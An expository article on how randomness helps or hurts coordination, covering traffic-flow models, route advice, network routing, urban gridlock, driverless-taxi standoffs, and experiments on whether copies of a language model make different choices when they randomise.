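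Randomness causes jams by making drivers brake harder than necessary. *Statistical Physics of Traffic Flow* points out that if drivers brake at random before they check the gap, jams no longer form spontaneously. In the example, B would accelerate to 3, drop to 2 at random, and then slow to 1 because of the gap, which is the speed it would have reached without the random braking.

When cars can move at most one cell per step, an exact formula gives the flow. With half the cells full and no random braking, every car moves in every step, and 1,800 cars pass a given point each hour. Random braking with *p* = 0.25 cuts the flow by half, to 900, rather than by a quarter, because drivers who brake also hold up the cars behind them.

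Nagel and Schreckenberg's randomness represents imperfect human driving, but injected noise would have the same effect. Jams can also have other causes. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) studies a deterministic model of cars on a circular road, in which smooth flow and stop-and-go waves are both stable over a range of densities. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) shows that noise can produce waves in a model that would otherwise return to smooth flow after a small disturbance. Reducing random braking should therefore help, but it does not guarantee smooth traffic.

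### One steady car

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested the opposite of random braking in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They asked the drivers of 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track to follow the car ahead and close any gaps. Stop-and-go waves appeared within one to three minutes. One car then switched to steadier driving while the others drove as before.

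The driver of the steady car aims for the average speed of the traffic and goes slower only for safety. Suppose the car ahead alternates between six seconds at 10 metres per second and six seconds at 5. A car that follows at a constant 7.5 covers the same distance over each cycle. The gap between them grows and shrinks by 15 metres, and the drivers behind the steady car have no wave to react to.

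The three experiments differed in who controlled the car and how it obtained its target speed. The table gives the changes from the period when waves first appeared to the best period of control.

| Control of the steady car | Variation in speed (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, target set from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, target set from outside | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
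| Automatic, own measurements only | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The waves came back after the automatic controller in the top row switched off, which is good evidence that it had been suppressing them. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Stern and colleagues ran each version only once and choosing the best period makes the benefit look larger. In the automatic experiment with an outside target, traffic flow was even higher after control ended (2,133 cars per hour) than at its best under control (2,085), though speeds were more uneven. The controller also needed a suitable target speed. A target of 7.5 metres per second almost matched the average speed of the traffic, but when the target was 8.0, the wave returned.

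Only the version that used just its own measurements counts as a decentralised protocol. It smoothed traffic and saved fuel but did not increase the flow, so local information was enough for part of the benefit.

On an open road, other drivers can change lanes, and traffic does not circle back to the same steady car. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested one such car, part of a larger trial of 100 automated vehicles, in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. The variance of speeds was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres.

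The 50 per cent fall in variance on the motorway is smaller than the fall on the track, where even the version with only its own measurements reduced variance by 79 per cent. The motorway figure also comes from comparing traffic ahead of one car with traffic behind it on one morning, so some of the difference may have had other causes. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) grew out of further motorway experiments in autumn 2025.

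### Models in which noise clears jams

Random changes of speed, or noise, might still help traffic that has already jammed. *City traffic jam relief by stochastic resonance* (2014) simulates cars on city streets, starting from jams of different sizes. Without noise, small jams develop into evenly spread traffic, while large ones leave cars bunched along the streets. With noise, every starting point leads to the same kind of traffic, and for several sizes of jam the average speed is higher than without it. This is consistent with Nagel and Schreckenberg, because their cars start in smooth traffic, which noise can only disturb, while it could improve traffic that is already jammed.

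In *The Noise-Perturbed Onset of Chaos*, Tellez-Flores and Robledo (2026) propose noise as a general model of how jams dissolve. They start from a quadratic map, a formula that uses the square of each number in a sequence to produce the next. As one setting of the formula changes, the sequence goes from regular to chaotic. Exactly at the transition, a sequence with a little noise follows the noiseless pattern for a time that depends on the strength of the noise, then becomes irregular. They base a model of a congested multilane road, with variants, on this change to irregularity.

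The resulting traffic behaves like molten glass as it sets. Movement stalls on a plateau before it resumes, and depends on how long the system has been running. *Parallels between the dynamics at the noise-perturbed onset of chaos* (Baldovin and Robledo, 2005) had already compared noisy maps to glass, so the new step is the application to roads. The abstract supports this step with mathematical analogies and mentions no traffic measurements. A resemblance between two kinds of slow movement is weak evidence that they have the same cause. It also gives a road engineer little to act on, because noise in a formula does not correspond to any particular thing a driver should do at random.

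### When everybody gets the same advice

Choosing a route is an anti-coordination game, since drivers do better on roads that others avoid. Suppose 1,000 commuters choose between two roads every day. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If 500 drivers take each road, every trip takes 20 minutes.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 drivers take road A, which takes 22 minutes, and the rest take road B, which takes 18. An app recommends B to everybody for the next day, so all 1,000 drivers take B and need 30 minutes. The app then recommends A, and the following day A takes 30 minutes. Each day the app recommends the road that was faster the day before, and that road becomes the slower one because everybody follows the advice. Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi described this danger in 1991 and called it overreaction. In simulations that Joachim Wahle, Schreckenberg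 and colleagues published in 2000, cars chose between two equal roads by their displayed travel times, and traffic swung back and forth because the times came from cars that had set out earlier.

If the app instead tosses a coin for each driver, road A usually gets between about 470 and 530 drivers. The average trip takes 20.01 minutes, less than a second longer than with a perfect split. The app could split drivers perfectly without randomness by sending every second driver to A. The coin is useful when no single app advises everyone, because separate apps can each toss coins without knowing what the others recommend.

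The drivers could also use yesterday's times more cautiously. If each driver on the slower road switches with a fixed probability, traffic still swings from day to day, but the swings become smaller as that probability falls.

| Probability of switching | Drivers on the busier road, in the long run | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 667 | 21.1 minutes |
| 10% | 526 | 20.03 minutes |

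The probability of switching roads plays the same role as the activation probability in network colouring, and it has the same drawback. If an accident pushes all drivers onto one road and each switches with a probability of 10 per cent, they need about a week to spread out again.

Independent choices balance less well in small groups. In 2007 Reinhard Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues reported an experiment in which groups of 18 people chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. In equilibrium, 12 would take the main road and 6 the side road. The averages came close to this, but the numbers kept fluctuating until the end. If each person had independently taken the side road with probability one third, the number there would typically have differed from 6 by about two, a third of that road's equilibrium traffic.

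Random advice can also share out the burden of taking a slower road. Suppose road B is five minutes longer than A but otherwise the same. If drivers choose for themselves, 625 take A and 375 take B, and every trip takes 22.5 minutes. The average trip is shortest when about 562 drivers take A. Trips then take about 21.2 minutes on A and 23.8 on B, which saves the average driver about nine seconds. A daily draw gives everybody the same chance of the quicker road, and a rota would also share it equally. Under either system, drivers sent to B would still be tempted to ignore the advice, because switching to A would save them about two and a half minutes.

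### Detours through a random point

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant used randomness to prevent traffic from concentrating in computer networks. Suppose about a million computers have 20-digit binary addresses, and each has a link to the 20 others whose addresses differ from its own in one digit. Each message travels by changing the digits that differ from its destination's address, one at a time from left to right, and a link carries one message per step.

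This fixed rule usually works well, but some patterns of traffic cause long delays. If every computer sends a message to the address formed by swapping the two halves of its own, all the messages from computers with the same second half meet at one computer after ten corrections. Of these 1,024 messages, 512 need the same link next, so the last one waits more than 500 steps on a journey of at most 20 links.

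Under Valiant's rule, each message first travels to a computer picked at random, then goes on to its destination. Both halves of the journey then look like random traffic, which spreads over all the links, whatever the pattern of destinations. All the messages almost certainly arrive within a small multiple of 20 steps, but the longest possible journey doubles from 20 links to 40.

Longer routes are a much bigger problem on roads. In a square city with a fine grid of streets, the average distance between two random addresses is two thirds of the city's width. A detour through a random third address doubles that distance and the amount of traffic on the streets. A short trip near the centre, a tenth of the city's width, would become about ten times as long. Random detours suit networks with spare capacity and unpredictable demand. In a city at rush hour, drivers would do better to choose at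 random among a few routes that are almost as short as the shortest.

### Gridlock in a street grid

Drivers who turn at random can also fill one part of a city while leaving another part half empty. Daganzo, Gayah and Gonzales (2010, final version 2011) explain this in *Macroscopic Relations of Urban Traffic Variables* with a regular grid of one-way streets, which they reduce to two rings of road that touch at one point, one for each direction of street. Cars circulate forever, and a fixed share of them cross to the other ring at the meeting point.

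Suppose a road carries the most traffic, 1,800 cars per hour, when there are 30 cars per kilometre. Beyond that, cars get in each other's way and the flow falls steadily, reaching zero at 150 cars per kilometre. With 50 cars per kilometre, each ring carries 1,500 cars per hour. If one ring has 51 and the other 49, the fuller ring carries 1,485 cars per hour and the emptier one 1,515. If one car in five crosses to the other ring, 297 cars per hour leave the fuller ring and 303 join it, so the difference grows. Daganzo (2010), in *Insights from Macroscopic Models of Urban Transportation Systems*, describes this as "congestion attracts congestion".

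The rings settle at about 83 and 17 cars per kilometre, where each carries only 1,000 cars per hour. The city loses a third of its traffic flow with the same roads and number of cars. If the average density exceeds 75 cars per kilometre, one ring fills up completely. The share of drivers who turn does not affect these outcomes, provided some do.

Daganzo and colleagues then let the turning share vary at random over time, and the results hardly changed. Randomness matters more in their simulation of a whole grid, where each driver turns independently. Sooner or later, enough drivers happen to turn in the same direction round a block to fill its four sides, and none of them can move. This would take astronomically long with few cars, but it takes a few hours when the roads are about a quarter full and less than an hour when they are fuller. These densities were similar whether drivers turned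 at 10 or 50 per cent of junctions. As with the stag hunters, random choices eventually lead the group into a state that is much harder to leave than to enter.

Traffic flows better when drivers respond to congestion. Daganzo and colleagues assume that some drivers refuse to turn from a less crowded ring onto a more crowded one. In the example, with no such adaptive drivers, even traffic is the only stable outcome up to 30 cars per kilometre. This limit rises steadily with the share of adaptive drivers, reaching 75 when they make up three quarters of the total. At 50 cars per kilometre, just over a third of drivers must adapt for even traffic to be the only stable outcome. Above 75, a complete jam remains possible however many drivers adapt.

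The gain therefore comes from adapting to congestion, and the drivers do not need to randomise. Unlike the commuters with the app, they do not overreact, because they respond to current conditions at the junction and only those about to turn can change the balance of traffic. If they all acted on old information, they might overshoot too.

There is little evidence from real cities. In Yokohama, measured traffic showed no sudden loss of flow at rush hour. Daganzo and colleagues attribute this to drivers adapting, but the streets never became full enough for a clear test. In a simulation of Nairobi, flow broke down at only about 40 vehicles per mile of lane. A few junctions there carry much of the traffic, so drivers have few other routes to choose from. Daganzo also discusses limiting how many cars may enter a crowded district, a remedy that relies on neither chance nor adaptation.

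### Standoffs between driverless cars

In many places, when cars reach a junction at the same time, each driver gives way to the car on the right. If four cars arrive, one on each side, every driver has a car on the right and they are deadlocked. Random waiting could break the deadlock. If each driver picks one of 20 waiting times at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them alone picks the shortest. The others must be able to see that driver start and hold back, because a tie for the shortest time could cause a crash, whereas in Wi-Fi it would only lose a message.

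The standoffs of 2025 and 2026 between driverless taxis were mostly of another kind. On 6 December 2025, three cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of them appeared to have hit each other and that the third had stopped on its way towards them. Waymo said that the two cars, both empty, had touched at low speed while turning in the street. Staff drove the cars back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). A random movement would have been a poor remedy, since there is good reason for cars that have just collided to stay where they are.

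Two weeks later, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county's transport authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Many similar cars failed at once, but there is no sign that they were mainly waiting for one another. Random waiting times would have given the cars an order in which to cross, but would not have helped those that would not cross at all.

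The same doubt applies to a case in Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move*, where two Waymo cars stayed put at a green light for 50 minutes until a driver stuck behind them called the police.

Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a Waymo in Austin, Texas, turned right into the wrong lane in early November 2026 and left a driverless Tesla stuck between it and a second Waymo. Tesla and Waymo develop their software separately, so the cars were not identical agents making identical choices. The Tesla could not have freed itself by randomising its own actions, because it needed one of the other cars to make room.

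## Do copies of one language model coordinate better when they randomise?

The driverless cars stuck in Austin ran different software, but agents built on language models are often copies of the same model. A language model generates text one short piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and then drawing one at random. Copies therefore have private randomness without anyone adding it. A temperature setting controls how random the draws are, through the same softmax formula that reinforcement learners use for exploration.

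### Why copies choose alike

Private draws separate agents only if several answers have similar probabilities. If a model choosing between A and B picks A with probability 0.9, two copies agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for fair coins. Training tends to produce such lopsided probabilities because it makes the most common or most welcome answers more likely.

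Reasoning before answering does not remove the problem, because the copies may all reason the same way. Two copies that have to name different cities may both reject Paris as too obvious, then settle on the same less obvious city.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of a model give the same answer. They put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 301 people and 16 models. One version asked for any valid answer, another promised a reward for matching a partner's answer, and a third promised a reward for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per version. The table shows how often two partners agreed.

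| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The copies responded to the rewards, but they still agreed almost seven times as often as people when they were supposed to differ. The rate varied widely between models. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 per cent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 per cent of the time, about as often as when they had no reason to differ. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and newer models may do better.

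The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them understood the task. When they had to differ, they usually discussed choosing something obscure. But this works only if the two copies pick different obscure answers. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar contrast in games with payoff tables. They told each of 13 models that it was playing a copy of itself, once and without communication. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where two copies that reason alike can both hunt stag. It scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games. In the XOR game, a score of −0.5 would mean that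 the copies chose differently in only a quarter of rounds, whereas they would choose differently in half of rounds if each flipped a fair coin.

GPT-5.6 Luna, however, scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. Random draws are unlikely to explain this, because two copies that draw independently from the same probabilities differ at most half the time on average in the XOR game. The copies probably used some difference between their instructions. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no number to tell them apart, but also write that they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the copies could see these labels, they could have coordinated with a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action".

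### Adding more randomness

A designer can make the draws more random by raising the temperature. When Ballestero and colleagues raised it to the highest setting that each of ten models allowed, copies agreed less often in all three versions. This made them better at differing, though still not as good as people, and worse at matching.

Asking for an explicit random choice worked better. When the models first listed up to 100 valid answers, then chose one at random, two copies agreed 12 per cent of the time. The choices were still far from even, since two copies drawing evenly from the same 100 answers would agree 1 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent if they had only the 12 months to choose from. Using two different models helped more than this extra randomness, as they agreed only 8 per cent of the time without making any lists.

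Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested copies that had to divide work over several steps. Two copies choose simultaneously among eight balls, without exchanging messages. If they choose different balls, they collect both. If they choose the same one, they collect nothing and lose a step. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, the copies never collected all eight balls within ten steps. After each collision, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls each copy should take.

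Raising the temperature separated the copies on some steps, but not reliably. The problem was the source of the randomness, because fair draws would solve this task easily. If each copy picked uniformly at random from the remaining balls, the chance of a collision would start at 1/8 and rise to 1/2 for the last two balls. The copies would need 5.7 steps on average, compared with four if they divided the work perfectly, and would finish within ten steps about 98 per cent of the time.

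Fair draws would do badly in the other version of the task, where both copies have to choose the same ball. With eight balls, the copies would match in only one step in eight on average. A higher temperature also lowered success in this version, so a team that faces both versions cannot rely on one high temperature for both.

Yuan and colleagues also asked each copy to predict its partner's choice and respond to it. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the copies had to match, but about 30 per cent of the time when they had to differ. A copy may expect its partner to take the most obvious ball and so take another. If its partner does the same, both predictions are wrong.

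Language models also have trouble following a probability they are given. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studies matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Models without a random-number tool almost always chose the same action. Even when the instructions specified how often to choose each action, the models usually chose the one they were told to choose more often. A random-number tool largely fixed this, but it did not ensure that models worked out the right probabilities themselves.

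### Language models as dining philosophers

In the examples so far, a wrong choice wastes one round, but in the dining philosophers problem it can stop the whole group. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gives this problem to groups of five copies, with forks instead of chopsticks. At each step, every copy can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. All five act at once, and a copy that gets both forks eats and puts them down. An episode lasts up to 30 steps.

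| Agents | Episodes | Episodes with deadlock (95% interval) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11 to 47) | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34 to 74) | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48 to 86) | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59 to 88) | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74 to 97) | 0.15 |
| Random actions | 30 | 13% (5 to 30) | 0.30 |

Agents that picked actions at random had the lowest rate of deadlock, although the interval for GPT-5.2 overlaps theirs. But they ate only about two thirds as many meals as the three best models, because a philosopher who acts at random often waits or releases a fork for no reason. Newer models have replaced all five models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

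DPBench also defines deadlock strictly, counting an episode as deadlocked as soon as each philosopher holds one fork, even though any of them could still release it. If five philosophers following Lehmann and Rabin's coin-tossing rule all picked up the fork on the same side, DPBench would count a deadlock, although their next tosses could free them.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari next changed the instructions and the communication for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

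| Condition | Episodes | Episodes with deadlock (95% interval) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 30 | 90% (74 to 97) | 0.15 |
| Vary the timing | 20 | 0% (0 to 16) | 0.28 |
| Fixed grab order | 20 | 0% (0 to 16) | 0.73 |
| Predict the neighbours | 20 | 5% (1 to 24) | 0.59 |
| One round of talk before each step | 30 | 87% (70 to 95) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of talk before each step | 20 | 0% (0 to 16) | 0.56 |

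Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the varied timing as randomisation, but this condition does not isolate the effect of randomness. The instructions tell a philosopher to wait sometimes for one or two turns before acting, and to act after a long wait, but supply no random numbers. They also warn that deadlock occurs if everybody grabs at once, which may have helped by itself. The instructions to predict the neighbours worked almost as well. They mention no random behaviour but suggest waiting when everybody is likely to grab.

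The three conditions without deadlocks ran for 20 episodes each, so their true deadlock rates could differ by several percentage points. They clearly differ in the number of meals. The fixed order, in which even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left, produced 2.7 times as many meals as varied timing, but shared them least evenly. On a scale where 1 means that all philosophers eat equally often, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.51 for varied timing and 0.69 for three rounds of talk.

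One round of talk barely helped, probably because all five philosophers announced their plans at the same time and couldn't then revise them together. Three rounds let them respond to one another before acting, but took four to five times as many calls to the model.

The same researchers later tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026). The philosophers now moved one at a time, in an order the program shuffled each round. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 per cent of 30 episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the rules and episode lengths differ, but they show that a random order of moves is not enough to prevent deadlock when the philosophers themselves behave alike.

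Agents can also avoid deadlock without getting any work done. Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller model, deadlocked in only 17 per cent of episodes, but its agents never ate a meal.

### The minority game

Larger groups face a similar problem when they compete for limited space. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when no more than 60 of its 100 regulars turn up. If the regulars all use the same rule to predict attendance, they all make the same choice and so make the prediction wrong, as the commuters did when they all followed one app.

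In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose A or B at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If all of them toss fair coins, the number choosing A averages 50.5, with a standard deviation of about 5. The average distance from an even split is about 4, so 46 or 47 players win in a typical round.

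Players who behave alike do worse. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* explains this by the variance of the difference between the numbers of players on the two sides. Each player who tosses a coin independently adds 1 to this variance, so 20 of them add 20. If those 20 always choose the same side as each other, they add 20², or 400. The average number of winners then falls to about 40 if the other 81 players still toss coins, and to zero if all 101 act together.

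A group can also do better than it would by tossing coins. *Minority Games* (2008) reviews simulations in which players use different rules to predict the winning side from recent results. If the players remember little compared with the size of the group, many of them act alike, and the group does worse than if they tossed coins. A longer memory makes their rules differ more, and the group then does better than with coin-tossing.

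In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language models play a version of the El Farol problem. In every round, each model decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had instead used the resource with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, three agents with one place would have overloaded it in 25.9 per cent of rounds, and four agents with two places in 31.25 per cent.

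This comparison makes the models look worse than they were, because they were instructed to maximise their own payoff rather than to prevent overload. An agent scored by using the resource when there was room or by staying away when there was not. In equilibrium, three selfish agents with one place would each use it half the time and overload it in 50 per cent of rounds. Four agents with two places would overload the resource in about 57 per cent. The smaller models therefore came close to the results of selfish players who randomise well. The larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson point out that the larger models' runs differed in more than model size.

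### When most players use the better model

A model that predicts the crowd has an advantage in the minority game only while few agents use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) work out how common the model can become before the advantage turns into a loss.

Suppose agents that use a weaker model choose A 60 per cent of the time, and agents that use a stronger model notice this and choose B 80 per cent of the time. On average, each weaker agent adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 votes to A's lead, and each stronger agent subtracts 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *f* is the share of stronger agents, B remains the less crowded side as long as 0.2(1 − *f*) > 0.6*f*, or *f* < 25 per cent. Above that share, the stronger agents crowd onto B and lose more often than the weaker agents do.

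In general, if the weaker agents choose their favoured side with probability 1/2 + ε and the stronger ones choose the opposite side with probability *q*, the threshold is 2ε/(2ε + 2*q* − 1). A more reliable model has a higher *q*, which lowers the threshold, so fewer copies are needed to outweigh the weaker agents.

The stronger agents could avoid the loss if some of them took the other side, but identical agents cannot agree on which ones. Instead, each can sometimes replace its choice with a private coin toss, which makes the group favour B less strongly. The table shows how often each stronger agent must do this to keep winning in the example when the population is large. A winner receives 1 point per round and a loser loses 1.

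| Share of stronger agents | Choices they must replace with coin tosses | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 89% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.02 |

Chong and colleagues prove that stronger agents can keep their advantage at every population share only by randomising more as their share rises. A fixed rate still helps a little. If the stronger agents in the example always replace half of their choices with random ones, the threshold rises from 25 to 40 per cent, and the loss beyond it is smaller. But when they are rare, this halves their payoff without any benefit. When nearly everybody uses the stronger model, its users can avoid a loss only by ignoring almost all of its predictions.

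Chong and colleagues then ran a pilot with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents saw which side had won each of the last three rounds. In one condition, each agent also received a private random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the Pro agents' average payoff minus the Flash-Lite agents' average.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Without random numbers | With random numbers |
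|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

Without random numbers, the advantage disappeared at a share of about 13 per cent, close to the 14 per cent that the formula gives for these models. This agreement is weak evidence, because the predicted threshold could plausibly lie anywhere from 7 to 25 per cent. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 is also smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The reversal with six Pro agents is clearer, because both runs showed a substantial loss. However, two runs of 50 scored rounds with one pair of models cannot establish a general pattern.

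Eleven players who choose by coin toss lose an average of 0.25 points each per round, which corresponds to about 4.1 winners out of a possible five. Eleven copies of Flash-Lite did about the same, losing 0.26. Eleven copies of Pro, the better model, did worse than both, losing 0.40 with only 3.3 winners per round.

Supplying random numbers did not restore the advantage, but the agents hardly used them. An obvious way to toss a coin with such a number is to choose A when it is below one half. The Pro agents' choices matched this rule 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, which suggests that only about a sixth of their choices followed the number. The instructions let them use the number however they liked or ignore it. The pilot therefore shows that agents given random numbers may not randomise, but not how well they would do if they did.

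### Private and shared identifiers

In an experiment in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents with a clear target used random numbers much more consistently. Four copies of a model each decided whether to participate in a task. They could not communicate, and they shared the goal of having a fraction *q* = 1/3 of the group participate. The group's loss was (*f* − *q*)², where *f* is the fraction that participated.

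Suppose each agent participates independently with probability *q*. A single yes-or-no choice of this kind has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), and the average of four independent choices has a quarter of that. Because this average is *q* in the long run, the expected loss equals its variance:

*q*(1 − *q*)/4 = (1/3 × 2/3)/4 = 1/18 ≈ 0.056

If all four agents act on the same draw, either everybody participates or nobody does, and the variance is not divided by four. The expected loss is then 2/9, or about 0.222, which is worse than the 0.111 when nobody ever participates. Choosing one agent in advance would reduce the loss to 0.007.

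The instructions did not ask the agents to randomise, but in some conditions they included an identifier, a 32-character string that can be read as a very large number. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually participated if this number was in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had its own random identifier, this fixed rule worked like an independent random draw. Both models' losses were between 0.041 and 0.051, slightly below the level for independent draws.

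When all four agents saw the same identifier, it worked like a shared coin. Each agent still participated about as often as before, but 91 per cent of the 64 Sol groups were unanimous, compared with the 19 per cent expected from independent choices. The Sol groups' loss rose to 0.21, almost as high as if all four agents had acted on one draw, and the Gemini groups' loss was 0.19. Checking agents individually would have missed the problem, because each agent's participation rate looked reasonable.

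Identical instructions alone did not cause this. Sol groups without an identifier were unanimous 39 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected if agents chose independently at the same rate of participation. The ordinary random sampling that generates a model's text therefore kept Sol's choices fairly independent until the agents had a common number to base them on. Gemini agents without an identifier never participated.

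Different identifiers do not help if they all begin the same way. Many computer systems use identifiers that begin with the time of their creation. When four agents received identifiers from the same millisecond, all four numbers lay near the bottom of the range, so almost every agent participated. The loss was 0.385 for Sol and 0.368 for Gemini. Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 did not divide the work sensibly either. Sol agents 1 and 3 participated in more than 90 per cent of groups, agent 2 almost never participated, and agent 4 participated in about a third.

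Ezaki and colleagues then explicitly told the agents to participate randomly and independently with probability 1/3. This only partly helped. Before the change, sharing an identifier raised the loss by 0.17 for both models compared with private identifiers. Afterwards, it still raised the loss by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, and 61 per cent of Sol groups with a shared identifier remained unanimous. Without any identifier, Sol participated in only 3 per cent of its answers and Gemini in none.

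Private random numbers worked much better. Across Sol, Gemini and a third model, GPT-6 Luna, agents participated exactly when their number was below 1/3 in all 768 answers, although nobody had told them how to use it. The agents in the minority game pilot may have ignored their numbers because they had no such target and would have had to work out for themselves how often to randomise. They also had a history of results, which seemed a better guide. The models differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison why the agents ignored their numbers.

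The identifier results also depend on seemingly minor details. When Ezaki and colleagues relabelled the shared identifier from "agent_id" to "record_id", Sol's loss fell from about 0.21 to 0.149, and most Gemini agents stopped participating. They ran each condition once, with groups of four, on commercial models whose behaviour may change with an update. A designer who wants independent choices would do better to draw a separate random number for each agent in ordinary code and to state the probability with which the agent should act.

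## Would a fixed rule or a shared signal do better than private randomness?

Private random numbers let copies of a language model make different choices, but their independent draws still sometimes clash, and a clash can be very harmful. Suppose two identical cars meet at a junction. A car that goes while the other stops earns 1, and a car that stops earns 0. If both go, they crash and lose 10 each.

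If the other car goes with probability *p*, going earns 1 − 11*p* on average. Stopping earns 0, so the two choices are equally good when *p* is 1/11. In the only equilibrium where both cars follow the same rule, each therefore goes one time in eleven and earns nothing on average. A designer who sets one probability for both cars can do slightly better, since each car then earns *p*(1 − 11*p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1/22.

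| Rule | Average payoffs | Both go | Nobody goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private randomness, *p* = 1/11 | 0 and 0 | 0.8% | 83% |
| Private randomness, *p* = 1/22 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.2% | 91% |
| Fixed priority | 1 and 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Shared coin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

If neither car goes, they can try again. At *p* = 1/22, it takes 11 rounds on average before either car moves, and the chance that both then move at once is 1 in 43. Lowering *p* to 1/220 cuts that chance to 1 in 439 but raises the average wait to 110 rounds.

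### Fixed priority

If the car on the main road always goes first, the pair earns the maximum total of 1 in every encounter, but that car gets all of it. The car on the side road may also wait a long time, needing ten rounds on average to find a gap if the main road is occupied in 90 per cent of rounds. Priority that rises with waiting, as in Okumura's method for robots, prevents endless waits.

The cars can also take turns by the clock, with the main road going in even minutes and the side road in odd ones. Each then earns 0.5 per encounter without any randomness. However, a car that arrives alone has to wait half the time, even though no other car is there.

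### Why drivers obey a traffic light

A traffic light works like a shared coin flip that gives one road green on heads and the other green on tails. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light as long as the other obeys it. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green and will go, so going too would give a payoff of −10, while a driver who sees green knows that the other will stop and gets a payoff of 1 by going.

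Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, now called a correlated equilibrium, in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). A mediator draws a joint action at random, with probabilities that everybody knows, and tells each agent only its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no agent, whatever its recommendation, can raise its average payoff by doing something else while the others obey. An ordinary equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent. Roth (2017) points out in the lecture notes *NETS 412* that independent choices can never reproduce a traffic light's pattern. If each driver independently goes half the time, both go in a quarter of encounters.

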